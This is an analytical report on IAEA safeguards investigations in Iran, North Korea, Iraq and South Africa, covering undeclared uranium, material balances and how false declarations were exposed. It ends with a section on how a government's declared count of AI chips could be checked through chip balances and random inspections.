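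The two sides also disagreed about the containers. The IAEA assessed that Iran had dismantled some at the site and moved others, intact, to an unknown place in 2018. Iran said it had dismantled all of them, and showed officials footage to prove that this could be done faster than the agency thought. The footage could show only that Iran's account was possible. The dismantled containers would have been better evidence. In August 2023 Iran promised information about where they were, but it had not provided it by February 2025.

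### Varamin

Iran at first refused to let inspectors into two more locations. In June 2020 the IAEA Board voted 25 to 2 to call on Iran to cooperate. Inspectors reached Varamin that August and a site known as "Marivan" the same year.

The agency assesses that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant that milled uranium ore and converted it into oxide between 1999 and 2003. It believes staff there also made UF4 and UF6 on a laboratory scale. For much of 2003, Iran had denied ever testing the production of either compound. Most of the buildings were demolished in 2004, but sixteen years later inspectors found processed uranium particles of the kind such a plant would leave.

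Iran said the site was used to extract sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial salt, until 2004, when extraction stopped being economic. It said only one building had been changed, for a new use. By Iran's account, the IAEA objected that inspectors had found no trace of sodium sulphate, and Iran replied that this did not prove the salt had never been there. The reply is fair, because sodium sulphate dissolves easily in water and the site had stood in the open for years, but salt extraction would not explain the uranium.

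The IAEA thinks containers from Varamin went to Turquzabad, and says its samples support this. Iran objected that the claim depended on a single poor satellite image. Even if the IAEA is right, Varamin can't account for all the uranium particles found at Turquzabad, as the agency acknowledges. Milling and converting natural uranium does not change its isotopes, so the enriched and depleted particles found there must have come from somewhere else.

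### Marivan

The IAEA's information was consistent with Iran having carried out explosive experiments at Marivan behind protective shielding, to prepare for using neutron detectors. Weapon designers use such detectors to check whether a device releases neutrons at the right moment. Some of the evidence was photographs, which Iran said came from Israel and were of doubtful authenticity.

Inspectors found particles of depleted uranium. In spring 2023 Iran gave what the agency called a possible explanation for them, and the agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding. In a June 2025 note, Iran said that the buildings had once served a mine and that a bunker in the area had been a depot for defusing old munitions. It also said that scavengers looking for iron had demolished an abandoned building.

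The IAEA kept its assessment of the explosive tests but accepted that the uranium particles might have an innocent source. Without the particles as evidence, no physical sample connected the site with nuclear material, and the rest of the case depended on documents and images.

### Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, was the hardest site to investigate because it had been razed before the IAEA first visited in 2004. Iran says the city took the land for an expressway and that Iran gave inspectors the legal papers at the time. By 2021 the agency saw no point in returning, so it has no particles from its recent investigation to compare with the documents.

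The agency nevertheless reached a detailed assessment, which it gave Iran in January 2022. It concluded that staff at the site had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to produce flakes, and had chemically processed the flakes at least twice. Iran had declared neither the metal nor the work. In a 2025 note, Iran complained of new accusations about "explosively-driven neutron sources", which shows what the agency thought the work was for. These sources use explosives to compress a material so that it releases a burst of neutrons, and they can serve the same purpose in a bomb as the initiator that Iraq's designers had worked on.

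The agency told Iran in the same month that it no longer considered the issue outstanding, though it had not cleared Iran. Iran was supplying no information, the site was gone and nearly twenty years had passed, so the agency expected to learn nothing more there.

### The uranium missing from the laboratory

An ordinary material balance provided a possible physical link to the metal disc. Iran conducted uranium metal experiments at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran between 1995 and 2000, and admitted them in 2003. It declared how much uranium remained as metal and how much had gone into solid waste.

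In March 2022 Iran dissolved the metal and waste at its conversion plant in Esfahan. Iran declared that they contained 302.7 kg of natural uranium, but inspectors found a different amount when they checked the result.

An operator can easily hide a loss of uranium in the figure for waste, because operators measure waste far less accurately than other material. Suppose a laboratory starts with 100 kg of uranium, makes 60 kg of metal, and produces waste containing 30 kg, while the other 10 kg goes elsewhere. If the operator records 40 kg in the waste, the books balance until someone measures the waste properly. Dissolving the waste makes a proper measurement possible, because a well-mixed solution gives a far more reliable sample than a drum of rubble and slag.

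In February 2024 Iran sent corrected accounts, which resolved the discrepancy at the conversion plant only by lowering the recorded amount of uranium that had arrived in the waste. This meant the waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003 and 2004, so the shortfall was now at the laboratory and in the metal experiments of the 1990s. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement error could not explain the shortfall, and that summer it raised its estimate of the missing amount.

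In October 2024, Iran said that the agency's evaluation was wrong and that the conversion plant's accounts "must be revised". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran withdrew its corrected accounts that month, so the discrepancy at the plant reopened as well.

Iran's main defence is that the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003 and that inspectors had checked it repeatedly. A seal can show that nobody removed anything afterwards, but not that the drums held the declared amount when inspectors sealed them. If Iran overstated the waste in 2003, the sealed drums would still have held less than the declared amount nineteen years later.

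The agency's May 2025 assessment linked the laboratory to the other sites in two ways. The metal experiments had produced the same kind of material as the disc at Lavisan-Shian, and some of the uranium used in them was missing. The agency also reported particles with the same signature at the laboratory and at Turquzabad. Iran called this claim unprecedented and unproven. Both links are circumstantial. The missing uranium could have gone into the disc, but a material balance cannot show where it went.

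### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked the agency for a comprehensive account of Iran's undeclared material, and received it on 31 May 2025. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and nuclear-related activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It assessed that the three sites had been part of an undeclared "structured" nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad until 2018, and that nobody outside Iran knew its current location.

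Marivan was not among the three. The agency had assessed that Iran used nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, but only that it had planned to use some at Marivan. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a government has to declare its uranium but might not have to declare an explosive test that uses none, even an alarming one.

The agency also said in the assessment that it had no credible indication that a programme of this kind was still going on. It was currently concerned about the uranium it could not find and Iran's growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It noted that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing uranium at that level.

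Iran's Permanent Mission rejected nearly all of this in its June note. It argued that the Board had closed these questions in 2015, that the agency was repeating claims from a government that sabotaged Iranian plants and killed Iranian scientists, and that several accusations were new and had never been raised with Iran. If the last point is true, it is a reasonable complaint about procedure. The argument from 2015 is weaker. Inspectors took their samples in 2019 and 2020, so the Board's decision could not have covered the uranium they found, and Iran still had a duty to declare it.

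The note attributed the particles to sabotage. In a September 2023 letter, Iran had written that outsiders might have contaminated the sites, since it could find no other origin for the particles. By 2025 it claimed that its security services had found clues, and said it had shown traces of sabotage to a senior IAEA official on 28 May. Iran said it could not offer recordings because the cameras at Turquzabad were installed only after the media had named the site.

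Sabotage is conceivable, since Israel had a motive and its agents had just shown they could enter a guarded warehouse in Tehran. But they would have needed to obtain several types of uranium and spread them at more than one site before the inspectors arrived. Planted dust also would not explain why the laboratory's waste held less uranium than Iran had declared. And if Iran suspected a plot at Turquzabad, it had good reason to leave the ground undisturbed and invite inspectors to look.

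The agency did accept some of Iran's explanations, including those for the depleted uranium at Marivan and, according to the Congressional Research Service, for particles enriched to 83.7 per cent at the Fordow enrichment plant. The Fordow particles were potentially more alarming than anything at Turquzabad, since they were close to the 90 per cent enrichment usually associated with weapons.

### Non-compliance, and then the attacks

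On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" about undeclared material at several sites. As with North Korea, the Board relied on what it could establish most easily, a record of unanswered questions, and did not have to decide what the uranium had been for. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course.

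Iran replied the same day that it would launch a new enrichment plant in a secure location. It told the agency that the plant was at Esfahan and that inspectors could examine its design. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning.

The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes affected seven plants that had held nuclear material, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. On the first day, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded plant. The exchange appears in the IAEA's September 2025 report.

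The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it. In September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Later that month Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the JCPOA had lifted. On 20 November the Board demanded precise information about the uranium stock, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

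In February 2026 the Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, carried by WDEF, that Iran had let inspectors into undamaged plants but not the bombed ones. The visits stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel, in June and September.

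On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three of the Board's 35 members voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). China and Russia can veto any new punishment. The four governments behind the resolution argued in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency's rules had required this report since the finding of June 2025.

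Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and said that what the Board called non-compliance resulted from the attacks, as reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). This is a strong argument about the missing inspections, but it can't explain the non-compliance finding, which the Board adopted the day before the attacks began and which concerned six years of questions about old uranium.

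In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further strikes, though it affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allowed. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran was also worried about confidentiality, because the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. This fear has some basis, since Iran had declared the plants that its enemies bombed, and a list of where its surviving uranium lies would interest those enemies too. In May 2025 two inspectors had also mistakenly taken pages describing the inside of Fordow to Vienna, although the agency says the pages held nothing that endangered the plant. The four Western governments called Iran's position "stonewalling" at the Board on 19 November,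 according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

### A balance with no closing figure

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026) gives Iran's last known stock of enriched uranium as an estimated 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025. This included 440.9 kg as UF6 enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that material, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. At 60 per cent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

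These figures are an opening stock. The agency cannot close the balance because it does not know what Iran has added since, what it has removed or lost, or what is there now. It normally aims to check a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium once a month, because a country could quickly turn the material into weapon components. By mid-November 2026, it had not seen Iran's stock for seventeen months.

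Between measurements, inspectors depend on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that nothing has changed. If a cylinder's seal is intact and a camera has watched the storeroom, they can rely on a weight taken months earlier. Once the record breaks, they can no longer assume that weight is current. They can measure everything again when they return, but the new measurement may be consistent with several accounts of what happened during the gap. The following figures are invented, apart from the opening stock.

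| 60 per cent enriched uranium, kg | Bombs destroy some | Someone removes some | Someone removes some and Iran makes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 13 June 2025 | 440.9 | 440.9 | 440.9 |
| Made since then | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Destroyed in the attacks | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Secretly removed | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Found when inspectors return | 390.9 | 390.9 | 440.9 |
| Apparent shortfall | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Fifty kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent enrichment contains 30 kg of uranium-235, more than a significant quantity. The shortfall in the first two columns is the same whether the uranium is scattered in a collapsed tunnel or has gone to a secret workshop. Inspectors could search the rubble for uranium residues, but they would struggle to recover enough to account for every kilogram. Iraq created a similar problem in 1991 when it destroyed equipment without witnesses. The last column is worse because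 the stock matches the old figure exactly, so nothing appears to be missing.

Before the attacks, the agency could have told these cases apart because it would have seen the enrichment plants running or a seal broken. Now it has only partial evidence. Araghchi said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium was "under the rubble" and that Iran had no plan to recover it. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, testified the same month that Iran had not resumed enrichment. A month earlier, the IAEA had told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Esfahan tunnels where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The vehicles could have been there for repairs, to guard the uranium or to remove it, and the agency asked to go in and count the uranium. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.

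To rule out the last column, the agency would have to show that Iran could not have enriched more uranium in the gap. It would need to know how many centrifuges Iran has and to see the new plant at Esfahan. Inspectors have not been able to check Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the JCPOA's extra monitoring, and the agency says its knowledge of centrifuge production "cannot be restored". In its confidential report of 13 November 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it still did not know exactly where the Esfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

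## What exposed the false declarations, and what did not

The table compares six declarations by North Korea, Iraq and Iran. Five were false, and North Korea's 2008 letter on enrichment very probably was too. The time listed for each runs from the declaration until measurements contradicted it or the government revealed what it had hidden.

| Declaration | First sign of falsehood | Who supplied it | Confirming measurement | Time to exposure | Still unknown |
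|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992: 90 g of plutonium from one campaign | Plutonium of the wrong age and composition | Inspectors and partner laboratories | Americium and plutonium-240 ratios | 2 months | Amount of undeclared plutonium |
| North Korea, 2008: no HEU programme | Enriched particles on tubing and papers | US laboratories | None; North Korea showed a visitor its plant | 29 months | Origin of the particles; whether it was making HEU |
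| Iraq, April 1991: no secret enrichment | Tarmiya's layout and buried magnets | Inspectors and foreign reconnaissance | Uranium particles at Tarmiya | 11 weeks | Whether Iraq had a separate, unconnected programme |
| Iraq, July 1991: no work on a bomb | Hidden weapon documents | A source in Iraq, through another government | None; the evidence was on paper | 3 months for the research, 4 years for the aim | How far the designs had got |
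| Iran, February 2003: no uranium used in centrifuge work | Unreported import, then missing gas | A supplier state, then inspectors | Enriched particles at Kalaye, many from imported parts | 8 months | Origin of some particles |
| Iran, October 2003: a "full picture" that left out three sites | Stolen archive | Israel | Uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin | Over 15 years | Where the material is now |

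How long each false declaration took to expose depended more on how soon inspectors reached the right building than on the size of the lie. In North Korea, inspectors were within weeks taking samples in the plant that had separated the plutonium. In Iran, exposure took fifteen years, and most of that time passed before anyone told inspectors about Turquzabad.

### What the exposed cases have in common

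In four of the six cases, inspectors confirmed the lie from a physical trace that already existed when officials wrote the declaration. By the time North Korea made its declaration in May 1992, for example, it could no longer change the isotopes in its plutonium. Bomb design leaves far less physical evidence. Iraq's calculations and drawings came to light only through documents, and Iraq admitted their purpose only after a defection. Iran razed the Lavisan-Shian site before inspectors first visited, and the IAEA stopped pursuing the question without a sample to support its case. Inspectors can expose a lie from documents alone, but they then have to rule out forgery and allow for the possibility that staff exaggerated to please their superiors.

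Who chose the samples also mattered. Inspectors picked the surfaces they swiped in 1992, but in 1994 North Korea would not let them pick fuel rods, and they never learned whether it had replaced the reactor's first load of fuel. A declarer can still hand over incriminating evidence by mistake, as North Korea did with the aluminium tubing. But the analysts did not know where the tubing had been, so they could not agree on how to interpret the particles.

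A false account is harder to sustain when it has to fit several measurements at once. Iran's claim to have lost some uranium dioxide stood for five years while it had to match only a weight, but failed once it also had to match isotope measurements. North Korea's story about old waste could perhaps explain one of the unexpected plutonium dates, but not the other. But a measurement that conflicts with a declaration does not always indicate a lie. Iran's plutonium looked too young for its declared dates in two rounds of sampling, and the IAEA eventually accepted those dates.

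North Korea underestimated swipe sampling, but the method did not need surprise to work. In the interviews published by PNNL, Hooper recalls that the agency later ran field trials of environmental sampling and that any member of its Board could read the full results in his office in early 1995. Two did, "the Iranian and the Israeli". Iran's government could therefore have learned what the method could do eight years before inspectors swiped Kalaye Electric. That does not prove that the people who ran the workshop knew, but their renovation suggests that somebody did, and the laboratories still found enriched uranium.

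Inspectors exposed North Korea's false plutonium declaration without outside information, because the evidence was in a plant that North Korea had declared. They needed outside information much more for sites that a government had not declared, such as Turquzabad or the two buildings in Baghdad. But tips can be wrong. Baute says that when he joined the Iraq team, it had already followed tips to many sites that had nothing to do with nuclear work. This did little harm in Iraq, where inspectors could go anywhere. Elsewhere, a special inspection that found nothing would damage the agency's credibility and make the next request harder.

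### South Africa's missing uranium

South Africa's uranium balance did not close either, but the IAEA eventually accepted its declaration. Between 1978 and 1989 the country produced HEU at the Y plant, a pilot plant near Pretoria, and used some of it to build six bombs. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this broke no safeguards promise. It then dismantled the bombs, joined the treaty in July 1991 and sent the IAEA its initial report on 30 October. The report did not mention the bombs, but it listed hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, which SIPRI (2020) calls the first official indication of a weapons programme.

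An enrichment plant's material balance compares the uranium-235 that enters with the amount in the enriched product, the depleted waste and the equipment. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" in this balance at the Y plant, and another at the larger Z plant, which made low enriched uranium for power stations.

The IAEA did not publish the size of either gap, and South Africa kept its total stock of HEU secret. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1994) worked out the Y plant's gap from other figures. The plant left 370,643 kg of depleted uranium averaging 0.456 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.711 per cent in the natural uranium it started from. Multiplying the difference by the mass of depleted uranium gives about 945 kg of uranium-235 that must have gone elsewhere. Cochran assigned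 752 kg of this to HEU, and the rest mainly to reactor fuel and to filling the plant at start-up.

South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation had said that the uncertainty in this calculation was 526 kg at two standard deviations, which was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran took "more than five times" to mean between five and six times, which gives the following balance.

| Uranium-235 at the Y plant | kg |
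|---|---|
| In the depleted waste | about 1,690 |
| In HEU, calculated from the waste | 752 |
| In HEU, as South Africa presumably declared it | 647 to 664 |
| Apparent gap | 88 to 105 |
| Expected error (one standard deviation) | 263 |
| Gap divided by error | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The gap was well within measurement error, but it equalled about four significant quantities. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that South Africa's seven bomb cores, one of them for an unfinished weapon, contained 385 kg of HEU. At that rate, the missing uranium would have made about two more cores. The uncertainty was 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities, so the balance could not show whether South Africa had hidden uranium.

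The error was so large because the plant's managers had seen little value in the waste and had not analysed it accurately. They stored it in cylinders filled in layers, with 0.2 to 0.6 per cent uranium-235. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the average uranium-235 content shifts the result by 37 kg.

### How inspectors reduced the gap

The inspectors needed to estimate production without relying on the waste. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of its records went back to the mid-1970s. South Africa first offered the Y plant's operating records. After the IAEA judged these insufficient, it added accounting records for both plants, import figures and the Y plant's electricity consumption since 1980.

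Hooper used operating records and hand calculators to reconstruct fifteen years of the plant's operation. An enrichment plant's output depends on how many separating units are running, how much uranium enters and how enriched the product is, so an analyst can use daily logs to calculate the most HEU it could have made. Hooper says in the PNNL interviews that he did not know South Africa's declared figure until he had given his own. This mattered because an analyst who knows the expected answer can adjust his estimates of uncertain losses until he reaches it.

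The logs alone would not have been enough to estimate the Y plant's production. The plant mixed uranium gas with hydrogen, and the two could react and leave uranium behind in the equipment. A large reaction of this kind shut the plant from August 1979 until the following April, according to Stumpf (1995), who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation. Hooper says he would have had no chance of estimating production without help from the plant's operators and the scientists who had studied its chemistry.

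Inspectors also had to consider whether South Africa had forged the records. It would not let them take the originals away but gave them samples, and laboratories in several countries dated the ink. Perricos says all the laboratories confirmed the dates. Hooper had never doubted the logs, because he came to recognise the habits of individual operators.

The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the declared HEU was consistent with what the Y plant could have produced. It said the team had substantially reduced the gap in the uranium-235 balance, but gave no figure for what remained. *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud*, by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, attributes part of the reduction to records of HEU that workers had recovered from the plant after it closed.

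The Z plant's gap had a simpler explanation. For one period, the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the waste than the accounting records did. Inspectors analysed samples of the stored waste and found that the operating records were right. The accountants had entered inaccurate nominal values instead of measured ones, and correcting the nominal values removed most of the gap.

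### Honest and dishonest discrepancies

The size of a discrepancy was a poor indicator of whether a state was being honest. South Africa could not account for roughly 100 kg of uranium-235 but had probably hidden none. In North Korea, traces of material on the walls of glove boxes were enough to expose the false declaration.

One difference was that measurement error could explain South Africa's gap, which depended on the least accurate figure in the balance. It could not explain North Korea's, because laboratories could measure the relevant isotope ratios well, and even a generous allowance for error would not make the country's waste match its product.

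New evidence also affected the discrepancies differently. In South Africa, more records and interviews narrowed the gap, and at the Z plant an independent sample confirmed the explanation. North Korea withheld the records that might have supported its claims about burn-up. At the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, Iran's corrected accounts only moved the shortfall from one plant to another, and Iran later withdrew them.

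Corrections alone are not a sign of deceit, since South Africa made them too. Inspectors later spent years measuring small amounts of HEU in thousands of waste drums, and Albright reports that this slightly increased the declared stock. The initial report was therefore incomplete, though apparently not intentionally. Iran's corrections in 2003 were different because they repeatedly replaced denials with admissions after inspectors had found contrary evidence.

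South Africa invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". This is good evidence that it was honest about its uranium, because inspectors with that access could have exposed a lie. But it was much less open about its past weapons work, which the treaty did not require it to disclose. The Institute for Science and International Security cites Stumpf's explanation that the government held back because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

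Inspectors came close to finding the weapons programme in 1992. Acting on information they had received, they visited Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor. South African officials said the air force used it as a store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing. According to Stumpf, South Africa had put up a corrugated iron shed there in 1987, over one of two shafts it had drilled for a nuclear test. This was probably the same building. South Africa never exploded a bomb at Vastrap, so the inspectors' finding was correct, but their samples could not reveal what the shaft was for. Von Baeckmann and colleagues write that officials readily gave access to such places while claiming not to know exactly what had happened there.

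The declared uranium was more revealing. Perricos says South Africa had far too much HEU to explain as reactor fuel, and that the IAEA would have had to say so if the government had not. President F. W. de Klerk announced the former weapons programme on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying its documents. The IAEA could still trace the weapons' HEU, because the surviving dismantling records matched the Atomic Energy Corporation's accounts. It could not trace the programme's natural and depleted uranium, because nobody had recorded its transfers.

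### Inspectors or intelligence agencies

In the PNNL interviews, Baute calls information from governments tremendously important but says it made up a limited share of what the IAEA learned in Iraq. He rejects the claim, which some people made before the 2003 war, that the agency had found nothing there except what defectors revealed. Hooper adds that, over time, much of the governments' information came because inspectors had asked for it.

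Both men worked for the agency, but the record partly supports them. Inspectors found the contradictions in North Korea's plutonium before governments gave them the satellite photographs of the waste sites. In Iran, they noticed the missing gas themselves. In Iraq, foreign intelligence knew little about the electromagnetic programme, and the inspectors' own photographs of Tarmiya helped reveal it. In 2003 the agency also exposed the Niger letters as forgeries, after intelligence services had passed them along for months.

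Intelligence deserves more credit than inspection for finding hidden places and documents. Inspectors would probably not have found the weapon papers in Baghdad without the leak, or known to take samples at Turquzabad. Even the particle results depended on governments, whose laboratories analysed the IAEA's first swipe samples. People disagree about the credit partly because they confuse finding a place with proving what happened there. A government's tip could rarely prove what happened, because other countries had no reason to trust it until inspectors had checked.

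For years the IAEA's Board did not want the agency to use tips from member states, because not every state could supply them. It made an exception for Iraq because it regarded the work there as disarmament, not safeguards. Hooper thinks the most important result of the Board's meeting on North Korea in early 1993 was that members accepted outside information as a normal part of safeguards.

### The lies nobody caught

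The six false declarations in the table are a biased sample because all of them were exposed. Nobody knows how many false declarations inspectors have accepted, so nobody can calculate how often inspectors catch one.

The bias also affects any conclusion about what helps expose false declarations. Suppose that governments have told 20 lies and inspectors have caught six, five of which left a physical trace. These figures could arise in two very different situations.

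| | Traces help | Traces do not help |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that left a trace | 10 | 18 |
| Of these, caught | 5 (50%) | 5 (28%) |
| Lies that left no trace | 10 | 2 |
| Of these, caught | 1 (10%) | 1 (50%) |

The six known cases are identical in both columns of the table, and only false declarations that were never caught would differ between the columns. The argument for physical traces therefore rests on physics and on comparisons within one case, rather than on how often traces appear in the table. A government cannot change an isotope ratio by rewriting a report. Iran's "lost" uranium allows a comparison within one case, before and after analysts checked the isotopes.

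Regular inspections in the 1980s missed Iraq's weapons programme. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war, it might be missing from the table because its false declarations would not have been exposed.

Even the powers inspectors gained after the war had limits. By August 1998 they had made almost 1,500 monitoring inspections in Iraq, many without notice. The IAEA still told its members that it could not guarantee to detect a small group of centrifuges or weapon studies done on computers. It added that inspectors would find it very hard to detect Iraq buying weapons-usable material directly from abroad, and would have to rely heavily on international controls.

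### Exposure without compliance

Inspectors had evidence against North Korea's 1992 declaration within two months, but North Korea never corrected it, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The IAEA's Board could not make the country open the waste sites, and the Security Council did not force it to.

Exposure can also make the next lie harder to catch. North Korea refused further swipe samples after seeing the results, and in 2006 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol two days after the Board voted to report it to the Security Council. But exposure can lead to better access for inspectors, as it did after Iran's admissions of October 2003.

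States also did not always become honest when they disarmed. Iraq ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, after losing a war and while under sanctions, but lied about it for years afterwards. South Africa gave up its bombs before any inspector had asked about them. Stumpf, who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, attributes this to a political decision made possible by easing threats on the country's borders and the prospect of ending its isolation.

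## AI compute: checking a declared count of chips

A government that wanted to hide AI work would have to hide compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the calculations they perform. Unlike plutonium, chips leave no residue for a laboratory to find after they are removed from a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that they are also hard to distinguish from other computers from a distance. But chips can be counted individually, carry serial numbers and come from very few factories. Inspectors could therefore compare a declared count with the records of the companies that made and sold the chips, then visit to check whether the chips are there.

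### What a declaration would contain

No international agreement appears to require governments to declare their AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed plans for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, all of which are still proposals.

One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty that sets a low threshold, covering any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find all such sets, list them and move them into declared buildings. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and could not destroy any without oversight.

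*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip makers report their output and sales to an international registry. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and buyers' records.

A declaration that inspectors could check in these ways would need at least the following entries.

| Entry | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Type and serial number of each chip | The manufacturer's production and sales records |
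| Owner | Purchase records |
| Building and rack | A visit, or a remote location check |
| Data centre sites | Satellite images and building permits |
| Power supply | Electricity records and visible cooling equipment |
| Transfers and retirements | The other country's import records, or supervised destruction |

Existing reporting rules cover only part of what a chip declaration would. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), or learns that it will. The notice concerns the model, so it need not list the chips or their location. Another EU rule requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use each year, but it exempts defence sites.

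The United States came closer to a chip declaration in October 2023, when President Joe Biden issued an order requiring companies to report the location and computing power of very large clusters. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. All these duties fall on companies, and none lets one government check another's chip count.

### The chip balance

Inspectors could test a declared total with a version of the nuclear material balance:

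missing chips = supplied − exported − retired − declared

"Supplied" means everything the country has made or imported. The figures below are invented.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Supplied, after subtracting exports | 112,000 |
| Retired | 5,000 |
| Expected stock | 107,000 |
| Declared stock | 100,000 |
| Missing | 7,000 |

If the supply count has a standard error of 3 per cent, or 3,360 chips, the shortfall is about two standard errors. Error alone would produce a shortfall this large about one time in fifty. That is a good reason to question the government, but an agency that ran the same check on fifty honest countries should expect about one false alarm.

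If 7,000 chips can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40 per cent of that rate, together they perform 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is more than twice the EU's notification threshold. The total may be an underestimate, since an H100 can perform almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second with the 8-bit numbers that many developers now use for training.

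Whether the gap matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The missing chips would reach the lowest limit in about four days and the highest in about eleven years.

The 3 per cent error is also much smaller than outsiders can achieve today. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Most of its 90 per cent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times that figure, which corresponds to a standard error of roughly 25 per cent. The following table applies different errors to the invented balance.

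| Error in the supply count | Standard error, chips | Gap of 7,000 divided by error | Gap equal to two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 28,000 | 0.25 | 56,000 |
| 3 per cent | 3,360 | 2.1 | 6,720 |
| 0.5 per cent | 560 | 12.5 | 1,120 |

A government could leave half its chips out of its declaration, and the gap between the declared count and public estimates would still be less than two standard errors. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' records, which could in principle reduce the error to almost nothing because chips can be counted. With a full list of serial numbers, inspectors could also identify which 7,000 chips were missing and ask about each one, as they did with machine tools in Iraq.

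The government could still explain away the gap by claiming it had retired 12,000 chips instead of 5,000. The draft treaty therefore forbids unsupervised destruction, which caused the same problem in Iraq.

### Random checks

The balance does not show whether the 100,000 declared chips exist. To test that, inspectors can pick entries at random and go to look. If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance that n checks find at least one is

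1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose 1 per cent of entries are false. The chance that 299 random checks all land on true entries is 0.99^299, or just under 5 per cent, so the checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of a large inventory, so 299 would also be enough for a million chips.

Random checks and the balance detect different false declarations. If the government lists the 7,000 missing chips as if they were still in its data centres, the declared total rises to 107,000 and the balance closes. But 6.5 per cent of the entries are then false, and 45 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the government leaves the chips off the list, checks on listed chips cannot find them, but the balance is again 7,000 chips short. To evade both methods, it has to falsify the number of chips supplied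 or retired.

The formula applies when inspectors choose the sample themselves after the list is final and spread it widely. Nvidia sells a system that holds 72 chips in one rack. If a government has removed whole racks, checking 299 chips in five racks reveals little more than checking one chip in each rack.

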